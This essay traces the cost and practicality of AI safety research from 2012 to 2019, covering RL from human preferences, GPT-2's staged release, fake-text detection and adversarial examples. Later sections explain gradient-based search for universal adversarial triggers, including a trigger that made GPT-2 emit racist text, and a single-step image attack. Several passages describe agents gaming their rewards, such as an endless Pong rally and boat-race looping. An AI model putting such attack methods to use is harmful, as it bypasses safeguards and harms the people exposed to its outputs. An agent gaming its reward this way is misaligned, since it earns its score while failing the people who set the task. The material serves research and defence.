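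In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a free package that included both physics simulations and Atari games. Every environment used the same few commands, so a researcher could test an agent on a pendulum task and then on Pong by changing one line of code. Environments designed for safety research soon followed, such as DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, which ran on a laptop.

Some versions of Gym's Atari games repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time instead of making the one it chose, to make the games less predictable. By default, Gym also passed on only every fourth frame. A researcher who missed either detail could spend days trying to work out why her scores differed from the published ones.

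### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used these tools for one of the best-known safety experiments of the decade, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People often cannot write down a reward for what they want, and an agent that pursues a badly written reward may earn a high score while doing something nobody intended. The team therefore had people judge the agent's behaviour and trained a second network to predict their judgements.

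Their system does three things at once. The agent acts in its world and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn as much predicted reward as it can. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip in each pair. The second network, the reward predictor, trains on those choices. It assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and the team assumed that the person's choice depends on the totals:

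probability of preferring clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. If they are 3 and 2, the predictor gives clip 1 a 73 per cent chance of being picked. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers the network's rewards for clip 1 and raises those for clip 2. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which reduces the 73 per cent to 71. They trained three predictors and mostly showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

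The team tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded the car for getting close to overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from early on. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The team also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

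One failure is especially relevant to safety. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The agent was optimizing for a predictor that had captured only part of what people wanted.

Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run. The other results are averages over three or five runs, most of them with simulated judges that always picked the clip with the higher true score.

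None of this needed much money. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari run at about $25, for a day on a machine with a K80 GPU, and the labelling at about $36 at the US minimum wage. The main Atari comparison seems to have taken around 13 runs per game, or 91 in all. Leaving out side experiments and failed runs, that comes to about $2,300 for computing and $250 for labelling, which even AI Impacts could have paid.

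### Eight months on one paper

Matthew Rahtz, the independent researcher with the $850 computing bill, set out to reproduce this experiment in his spare time. His account, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018), is valuable because researchers seldom write down how they got from an idea to a result. He writes that he expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took eight, partly because other things came up in his life and partly because every stage took longer than planned.

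He had most of the advantages of the period: TensorFlow, Gym, rented GPUs and his university's cluster of ordinary processors. He took the reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI's published code. Writing the program was fairly quick, but getting it to work in even a very simple environment, in which a dot had to move to the centre of a square, took four times as long.

The worst bug took a couple of months to find. Neural networks learn poorly when their inputs vary widely in scale, so programmers normalise the inputs by shifting and scaling them into a standard range. Rahtz had normalised the images fed to the agent but forgotten to normalise those fed to the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy still looked fine, so nothing pointed to the cause. He found it almost by accident, after noticing that a change that should hardly have mattered helped a great deal. Another time, he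 found that he had implemented dropout wrongly, and when he corrected it, training stopped working altogether.

Slow runs made this harder. In most programming, a person can test an idea within seconds, so trying many ideas works well. When each run took ten hours, Rahtz could lose a week on a handful of bad guesses. He became more productive once he ran fewer experiments, kept a detailed log, and sometimes spent several days thinking before starting the next run.

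Near the end, he reran three times, with the same settings, the version that had originally solved the dot task. It succeeded once, so from then on he had to repeat every test with several random seeds. Testing each idea on Pong with three seeds cost him about $15.

In total he used 442 GPU-hours and about 9,200 hours of processor time, and the bill horrified him. The processor figure understates the work, since 1,500 of those hours were on university machines with 4 to 16 cores each.

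According to the instructions in Rahtz's code repository, *learning from human preferences*, the dot task takes about an hour on a machine with a GPU, Enduro with real human feedback takes two and a half hours, and Pong takes 13 hours on 16 processor cores with no GPU. Running all three once with the finished program therefore takes about 3.5 GPU-hours, less than 1 per cent of what he used. An allowance of fifty runs per experiment, which is generous for an image classifier, would have been far too small. Rahtz also reached his goals without several refinements from the original paper, including the group of three predictors, but a reader of the paper could not have known which details were essential.

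### Why reinforcement learning was so unreliable

Professionals had the same trouble. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, describes reimplementing a published algorithm when he joined the company's AI team. He allowed two to three weeks, but it took him six. He had some experience with deep reinforcement learning, his knowledge of Theano carried over easily to TensorFlow, and the paper's first author was an intern on the same team.

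After fixing all the bugs, he trained the program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest tasks in Gym. The runs differed only in their random seed, and three of them failed.

Failures of this kind make debugging very slow. If correct code works in one run out of three, as with Rahtz's dot, a researcher who tests it once will wrongly conclude two times out of three that something is broken. She needs eight runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, or three with Irpan's pendulum.

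An agent's results vary so much because it produces its own training data. An agent that finds a reward early by chance will repeat the actions that led to it and learn quickly. Another may never find a reward, or may settle into a poor habit that it rarely departs from. Irpan shows a simulated robot that learned to flip onto its back and push itself along, because falling forward had earned it some reward early in training.

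For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, the algorithm Christiano's team had used for its robots, to make a simulated two-legged robot run. They trained it ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. According to a standard statistical test, a difference as large as the one between the two averages would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. If someone had labelled one group "new method", the difference would have looked like a discovery. The paper presents this as a single example of what can happen and doesn't estimate how often it does. But all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, and so did their own.

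They also compared three published versions of TRPO on the same running task with the same network. The original code scored 1,939 on average, a version from another benchmark scored 834, and the one in Baselines, OpenAI's collection of reference programs, scored 205. A newcomer who chose the Baselines version because it came from the best-known company would have got about a tenth of the original's score and might have blamed her own idea for the poor result.

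The differences came from details that papers often left out. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex made this complaint in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), after reproducing DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, at Brown University. Another algorithm, PPO, had largely replaced TRPO because it performed better. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports that a later study by Engstrom and colleagues concluded that small improvements in the code explained most of PPO's advantage. The 2020 paper's own experiments took more than 250,000 training runs to work out which choices mattered in five simulated robot tasks.

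Supervised learning, in which a network trains on a fixed set of examples with known answers, was much more forgiving than reinforcement learning. Irpan writes that small changes in the settings usually change the result only slightly, and that even a poor choice often shows some sign of learning, so the researcher knows she is on the right track. If his supervised code did no better than chance in 30 per cent of runs, he would be confident that it had a bug. Irpan also quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that supervised learning "wants to work", while reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

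Researchers working with images could often start from a pretrained network. By 2016, those working with text could download code for the same small language model in Torch, TensorFlow and Theano, and Al-Rfou and colleagues used all three versions to compare the frameworks' speed. A safety group willing to study classifiers or text models therefore faced a much lower barrier than one that wanted to study agents. Supervised experiments still took effort, and Caffe's developers wrote of months spent on replication. But these experiments had a fixed target, and after 2014 researchers usually had a working example to start from.

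### Engineers and chips

Six weeks of an engineer's time, at a salary of $100,000 a year, costs about $11,500, more than 13 times what Rahtz spent on computing in eight months. On these figures, labour was the larger cost of a deep reinforcement learning experiment, and a free GPU would have saved a charity only a small part of the total.

More computing power could save some of an engineer's time, but probably not most of it. Someone with a hundred machines can run all eight tests at once and have the answer the next morning, while someone with one machine waits more than three days. Rahtz thought the $25,000 in cloud credits that OpenAI gave each of its trainees was about enough for a person to stop worrying about computing power. Karpathy had a GPU cluster and ate lunch every day with friends who had spent years in the field, but he still needed about six weeks to get a basic algorithm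 to work half the time on a range of problems.

All three accounts come from people who succeeded. People who gave up presumably didn't write about it, so the typical newcomer may have fared worse than Rahtz. But all three were building an algorithm or a whole system from scratch, which Rahtz advised others against. He thought someone who wanted to do research would do better to find a paper with clean code and extend it.

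The difficulty eased somewhat after 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, a reply to Irpan from two years later, Chen Tessler argues that new methods had tackled most of the problems Irpan had listed. Progress was still slow for hobbyists. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes thousands of runs over much of two years to teach a program to play one strategy game, using modern frameworks throughout.

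Small charities were mainly short of people who had already made such experiments work. MIRI, for example, spent years trying to hire engineers. A charity without such a person could in principle have trained one, as Rahtz trained himself, but it would have had to pay a salary for most of a year before seeing a result, and that result would have been a replication of an existing experiment.

Copies could still be useful, however. The Center for Human Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley adopted Rahtz's program for its own research. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, CHAI's public repository for the new version, Cody Wild did most of the reorganising in the spring of 2020 so that the centre's researchers could add their own experiments to it.

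## Which trained models could be downloaded, and the staged release of GPT-2

A researcher could avoid most of the costs counted so far by starting from somebody else's trained model if the developer had published the weights, as developers usually did in the 2010s. Shevlane notes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work, that sharing software openly is routine and expected in AI research. Until February 2019, the main exceptions were game-playing programs. That month, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and held back the full version for nearly nine months.

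### Open and closed models by year

Image models were the first trained models available for download, starting with the copy of AlexNet that came with Caffe. Caffe's developers also set up the Model Zoo, a web page where users posted trained networks in a common format. Oxford's VGG appeared there in 2014. Google published weights for a version of its Inception network in December 2015. Early the next year, Microsoft released weights for ResNet, which had just won the main image-recognition contest. From then on, anyone with a gaming graphics card could run image classifiers about as good as any in the world.

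Comparable models for text came later. The word2vec vectors that Google released in 2013 are a table with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, and words used in similar ways have similar numbers. They were useful as part of other programs but could not write a sentence. Models that read whole passages, and that others could fine-tune, arrived in 2018. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang lists four, all of them open: ULMFiT from the teaching organisation fast.ai, ELMo from the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT.

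| Year | Model | Developer | Task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | word2vec | Google | Word vectors | Open |
| 2013 | AlexNet, retrained for Caffe | Berkeley | Images | Open |
| 2014 | VGG | Oxford | Images | Open |
| 2015 | Inception (third version) | Google | Images | Open |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | Images | Open from 2016 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | DeepMind | Go | Closed |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | Go | Closed |
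| 2018 | ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT, BERT | Various | Text | Open |
| 2018 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI | Dota 2 | Closed |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Text | Open in four stages |

DeepMind described AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in papers but never released the networks. In May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a program that followed AlphaGo Zero's published method and beat professional players. Facebook had trained it for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. The release gave safety groups a superhuman Go program whose network they could examine. OpenAI Five had no such substitute, and the public's only access to it was a few days of online play in April 2019. Groups hardly needed released versions of small agents, such as those that played Atari games, because they could cheaply train their own.

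### What weights allow

A paper reports what its authors chose to measure. With a demonstration, such as a web page that continues whatever text a visitor types, outsiders can choose the input but see only the output.

Suppose a language model gives some alarming next word a probability of one in 10,000. A visitor to the web page would need to request about 30,000 continuations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the word at least once. Someone with the weights can run the model once and read the probability of that word and every other word in the model's vocabulary.

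She can also record what each layer computes, switch off parts of the network, and fine-tune the model on her own text. With automatic differentiation, she can compute gradients for the input instead of the weights to find out how to change a prompt to get a particular response. Since the developer can't alter or withdraw her copy, another group can repeat the experiment years later.

### GPT-2 in four steps

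OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. The largest of its four sizes had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. According to *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, the model wrote a reasonable passage in about half of its attempts when the topic was common on the web. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

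OpenAI published a paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news, impersonations, fake social-media posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

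MIT Technology Review reported that AI researchers were immediately divided over OpenAI's policy, which some saw as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. It also reported that OpenAI did not begin to describe the policy as a "staged release" until May.

| Release in 2019 | Weights | Memory to run | Memory to fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 0.5 GB | 2 GB |
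| May | 355 million | 1.4 GB | 5.7 GB |
| August | 774 million | 3.1 GB | 12.4 GB |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6 GB | 24 GB |

The memory figures assume the same amount of memory per weight as the earlier estimate for the full GPT-2. OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and many 2019 papers use those numbers. A GTX 1080 Ti, with 11 gigabytes of memory, could run all four versions but could fine-tune only the two smallest without memory-saving tricks, so even a full release in February would have been of limited use to a group with such cards.

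In May OpenAI reasoned that many others could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. It also published about 250,000 text samples for each model size and sampling method, including the sizes it was still withholding, so that outsiders could study how to detect generated text.

OpenAI gave four partners access to the larger models. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to generate text, or did both. Each agreement took extensive negotiation. OpenAI conceded that this would be hard to repeat on a larger scale, and said that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage.

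Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. They first picked the most readable outputs by hand. Readers found stories from the version with 355 million weights credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 per cent of the time, roughly level with real *New York Times* articles. The researchers then ran the test without hand-picking, which had hidden the weaker outputs, and asked readers to score credibility out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the average scores as 6.07 for 355 million weights, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

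The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and the model produced text consistent with each ideology. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors identify text from fine-tuned models, and the University of Oregon wrote prompts to reveal the model's biases. All four projects dealt with bias or with people misusing a text generator. None of the partners was a group concerned about AI systems escaping human control.

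OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). The small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models since August. Solaiman and colleagues add that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because a motivated group could train its own copy.

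### Did withholding hurt the defenders?

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, estimated the price of training a copy in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The first GPT had taken 8 GPUs a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so he estimated that 80 rented GPUs could train it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He thought a government that wanted to sway an election could easily pay this, while many small organisations that might defend against such a campaign could not. He welcomed the breathing room, which he expected to last at least a couple of months, but wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

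Zhang was more certain, and distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Photoshop, for example, did little damage because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, questioned the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

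Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, were the only critics with measurements. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they built Grover, a model with the same design as GPT-2, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, the same as the largest GPT-2. Training it took two weeks on 256 TPU cores and cost about $25,000, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000.

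The team used Grover to write fake news and then tested which models could best recognise it. Each detector trained on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and then labelled new articles one at a time, a task on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | Weights | Accuracy on text from Grover 1.5B | Accuracy on text from Grover 355M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% |
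| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| fastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% |

Their explanation starts from how such models choose words. To keep the text sensible, a program usually ignores the least likely words and picks from those that make up, say, the top 96 per cent of the probability. People do not write that way. If each word a person writes has a 96 per cent chance of falling within the model's top group, the chance that 100 words in a row all do so is

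0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

or less than 2 per cent. In the machine's text, every word does. A detector can exploit this, but only if it ranks words in much the same way as the generator, and the best source of that ranking is the generator itself.

In the headline comparison, Grover scored 92 per cent and the best existing detectors scored 73 per cent. Much of that gap comes from size, since the winning Grover had more than four times as many weights as any rival. Among models of about 350 million weights, Grover led GPT-2 by 9 points. Grover also had the advantage of training on news, though the team gave BERT extra training on news as well. The detector was also an earlier snapshot from the same training run as the generator. In practice, a defender would have a model so similar to the attacker's only if the attacker had used a public one.

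Another experiment is more relevant to staged release. The team gave the detector only 16 to 256 examples from the largest Grover and filled the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller version. Accuracy was about 78 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent without the smaller model's articles. A small public model therefore helped a good deal in detecting articles from a large private one, though accuracy was still well short of 92 per cent.

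Grover's developers published the smaller models and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, objected to offering researchers only an interactive demonstration, because he expected it would either fail to stop malicious users or hamper research into defences. He argued that a serious adversary could pay $35,000 to train a model.

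Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release has benefits but replied that it also enables misuse, and that defences are far from impenetrable. They also had evidence against the Grover result. Their best detector used RoBERTa, an open model from Facebook that cannot readily generate text and is built differently from GPT-2. It recognised text from the full GPT-2 about 95 per cent of the time, and did better than a detector based on a GPT-2 of the same size. If an unrelated model is better at detecting generated text, defenders have less need for the generator's weights.

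Defenders still need text from the model they want to detect. OpenAI trained detectors on text from different sizes of GPT-2 and tested them on text from the full model. With the sampling method that proved hardest to detect, a detector trained on the smallest version, released in February, was right about 79 per cent of the time. One trained on the 774-million-parameter version, released in August, reached 95.7 per cent, almost the same as the 96.0 per cent for a detector trained on the full model's own text. By this measure, defenders with only the February model were at a real disadvantage, which had almost disappeared by August. The samples that OpenAI published in May had already reduced it, though they used simpler sampling methods and could not show what a fine-tuned model would write.

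An accuracy of 95 per cent is too low for a detector used alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1 per cent of them written by machines, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of posts of either kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 written by people. OpenAI, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), put the accuracy needed at 99.9 per cent or more and expected that websites would also have to look at who was posting and how fast. Earlier access to the weights would have helped researchers working on detection, but it probably would not have solved their problem.

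### Two public copies

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from the time, put the number at five. OpenAI did not name the groups, and said such conversations were awkward because they involved proprietary systems. Two groups described their copies publicly.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning, had no funding, and had never used a TPU or a transformer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he recounts that whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the staff of Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, and they usually gave him what he asked for. He trained his model for about a week on a pod of 512 TPU cores, which would have cost up to $26,000 at the rate the Grover team paid. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on other cloud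 services and worked for about 200 hours, some of them on a TensorFlow feature for linking several TPUs that was documented but had not been implemented.

Leahy announced the model on 6 June and said he would release it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. He then found that it was much weaker than OpenAI's, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In an *Addendum* to his post, he reports a perplexity of 44 on Wikipedia articles, against 19 for OpenAI's model, and 109 against 9 on a test of predicting the last word of a long passage. He had missed the problem earlier because he had let training text leak into his test data. He attributed the weakness to differences in the training setup, such as replacing Adam with a method that needed less memory. He thought the copy's writing was no more dangerous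 than that of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

He decided on 13 June not to release it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes his account, an hour with three OpenAI employees had not persuaded him, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. The argument was that someone would one day build a model that really was dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of taking each other's safety concerns seriously and allowing time for evaluation. Commenters pointed out that withholding the copy was symbolic, since it was weaker than the public model.

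This is a rare record of someone at a small safety nonprofit taking a position on access to a trained model, and he opposed release. Shlegeris was one employee and may not have spoken for MIRI, but his view would be surprising at an organisation that urgently needed open weights for its research. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued that open models help safety research.

The second copy of GPT-2 succeeded, using about $50,000 worth of free Google computing. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had no experience with language models either. They started from Grover's published code and settings and changed little except what the model was trained to predict. To imitate OpenAI's data, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, then removed near-duplicates and short documents. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report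 perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests.

Two students released the weights and data for their replication of GPT-2 in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. They argued that since two students could replicate the model, many others could too, and that the models were the best available means of detecting their own text. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI about details of the original model, without success.

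The difference between the two copies fits what Rahtz and Irpan found with reinforcement learning. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and wrote much of the setup himself, while Gokaslan and Cohen started with code that already worked at the same scale. Training a model of GPT-2's class later became much cheaper, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost at around $20.

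### Research on the small versions

On 1 April 2019, the people who ran LessWrong, a site where many safety researchers wrote, launched an account called GPT-2 that posted comments there as a joke. They had fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on all of the site's posts and comments. People close to the safety groups had therefore fine-tuned the small version within seven weeks of its release, before the full model was available.

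In August 2019, Wallace, Feng and colleagues published *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for short strings of words that make a model misbehave whatever text comes after them. One member of the team was an independent researcher.

Their search needs the weights. It starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the the the", and places it in front of a batch of texts. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the response the attacker wants. Inside the model, each word is a list of numbers, so a framework can compute the gradient of the loss for the numbers of each trigger word. The effect of swapping one word for another is then approximately

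change in loss ≈ (new word's numbers − old word's numbers) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the old word is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1), then replacing it with (0, 1) should change the loss by (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3, while replacing it with (2, 1) should raise it by 1. The program estimates this for every word in the vocabulary, which takes less work than running the model once. It then tries out the most promising candidates, keeps the best and moves on to the next position in the trigger.

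To attack GPT-2, the team wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a trigger that made similar text likely. They found a four-word trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 produce racist text even when the rest of the input was harmless, and it also worked on the 355-million-parameter version. The team measured the effect of triggers on other models' accuracy. Adding three words to positive film reviews cut one program's accuracy on them from 86 to 29 per cent. Adding a single word caused programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another to get almost every example of some types wrong.

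Someone with access only to a demonstration could in principle look for triggers by trial and error, but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings. Without gradients, they would have little guidance on which to try next.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that the GPT-2 trigger also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, which Meta released in 2022. The small version of GPT-2, which could run on a single GPU, was therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying at least this weakness.

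Other work in 2019 was closer to OpenAI's concerns. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake restaurant and product reviews that people found convincing, according to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues. A tool called GLTR coloured each word of a text according to the probability a language model assigned it, and raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54 to 72 per cent. The Allen Institute published a web page showing GPT-2's probabilities for the next word. Years later, the smallest version became a standard model for research into how language models work internally.

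### How long outsiders were locked out

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model from the public for 264 days after announcing it. It released a version with a quarter as many weights in less than three months, and one with half as many after little more than six months. An outside copy of the full model, of similar quality, became available at about the same time as the half-size version. Throughout this period, anyone could download a smaller model that wrote passable English and do anything with it that access to the weights allows.

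During those months, outsiders could not study behaviour that appears only at the larger sizes, but GPT-2 showed little of it. The full model wrote more coherently than the small one and its text was harder to detect, but the Cornell readers could barely tell it from the text of the version with half as many weights. Outsiders could have missed more in a staged release of a model whose largest version did something new.

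The staged release of GPT-2 could also have failed altogether if the weights had leaked. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Closed models were only a minor barrier to AI safety research before 2019. Developers published the best image classifiers within months and released GPT and BERT with their weights. Nobody had yet trained a language model like GPT-2 in 2015, so no laboratory was withholding one. Of the systems that stayed closed, only the game-playing ones were far beyond anything a small group could download or build.

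Access to the largest version also didn't give OpenAI's own safety researchers much of a head start. They used the 774-million-parameter version when they fine-tuned GPT-2 from human preferences in 2019, and outsiders had been able to download that model for a month when they published the work in September.

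## Safety research done on modest hardware from 2012 to 2019

Eight well-known studies from 2013 to 2019 illustrate how much safety research people could do with a gaming card, a laptop or a model someone else had trained. Four examine how classifiers fail, whether they can signal that they are failing, and what their neurons respond to. The other four examine agents that learn by trial and error and may earn their reward in ways nobody wanted. The earliest work appeared as research into odd properties of neural networks, and safety researchers took it up later.

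### How classifiers go wrong

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether a change too small to see could make a network mislabel a photograph. They took a picture that the network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label such as "ostrich", and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. Their program minimised

c × size of the change + loss for the wrong label

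and tried different values of c to keep the change small. It found a way to fool the network for every picture they tried. In AlexNet the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

Changes designed to fool a neural network did much more damage than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, designed changes of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while the network still classified half the digits correctly with random noise 16 times as strong. Images made to fool one network often fooled others too. A smaller network misclassified 20 per cent of the digits altered to fool a network with 200 units per layer, but it made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

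That search ran the network many times for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign of the gradient of the loss for each pixel

The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. A framework finds all the signs in one forward and one backward pass. With ε at 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read, the network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in these wrong answers.

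Many researchers had assumed that networks fail this way because they are so irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like simple sums. Suppose a classifier adds up the 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01. If every number moves by 0.007 in the worst direction, the total shifts by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5

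which would overturn most decisions. If the numbers move by the same amount at random, most of the effects cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.03. A change of 0.007 was all they needed to fool GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier of 2014.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a defence called adversarial training, in which the network learns from the average of two losses, one for the original picture and one for a copy newly altered to mislead the network. This roughly doubles the arithmetic. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, whereas training with random noise of the same size left the error rate above 86 per cent.

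A classifier that makes confident mistakes would be less dangerous if it could tell when an input was unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested about the simplest warning sign available. A classifier gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

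Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability a classifier gives its top label as a measure of how familiar the input was. If the classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 2 and 0, the top label gets a probability of 95 per cent. With scores of 3, 2 and 0, it gets 71 per cent.

A network's confidence in its answer is badly misleading if taken at face value. One network trained on digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent. But it tended to give real digits more, so comparing inputs worked much better than trusting the percentage. A picture of a familiar kind got a higher top probability than a photograph of an unfamiliar scene 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The method also worked on film reviews and speech. It did poorly when the unfamiliar material was close to the familiar. With a program trained to label parts of speech in newspapers, it scored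 only 61 per cent at telling blogs from newspapers.

In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, all at Google, used gradients to study what individual neurons in a network detect, without having to train a network themselves. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to make one chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Simple versions of this method produce static that activates the neuron but means nothing to a person, so the team shifted, rotated and rescaled the picture slightly between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. In GoogLeNet they found neurons that detect edges in the early layers, then textures, and then parts of objects such as dogs' heads.

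Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the photographs that most strongly activated a single neuron had something in common, but so did those that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons. If a network stores its information in combinations of neurons, images showing what each neuron responds to could be accurate and still miss much of that information.

### Agents that earn reward the wrong way

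*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, turned eight safety problems into nine small games, each played on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent receives a reward, and a second score that it can't see measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

In the boat race, the agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per move. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow gains 3 − 2 = 1 point every two moves, or 50 points in an episode of 100 moves. Sailing round the track earns the same, so the agent has no incentive to finish a lap. The hidden score counts only progress round the track. In another game, reaching the goal earns 50 points minus 1 per move. The direct route earns 45 points but pushes a box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. A detour that avoids this earns 43. The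 hidden score deducts 10 points for the cornered box, so the direct route scores 35 and the detour still scores 43.

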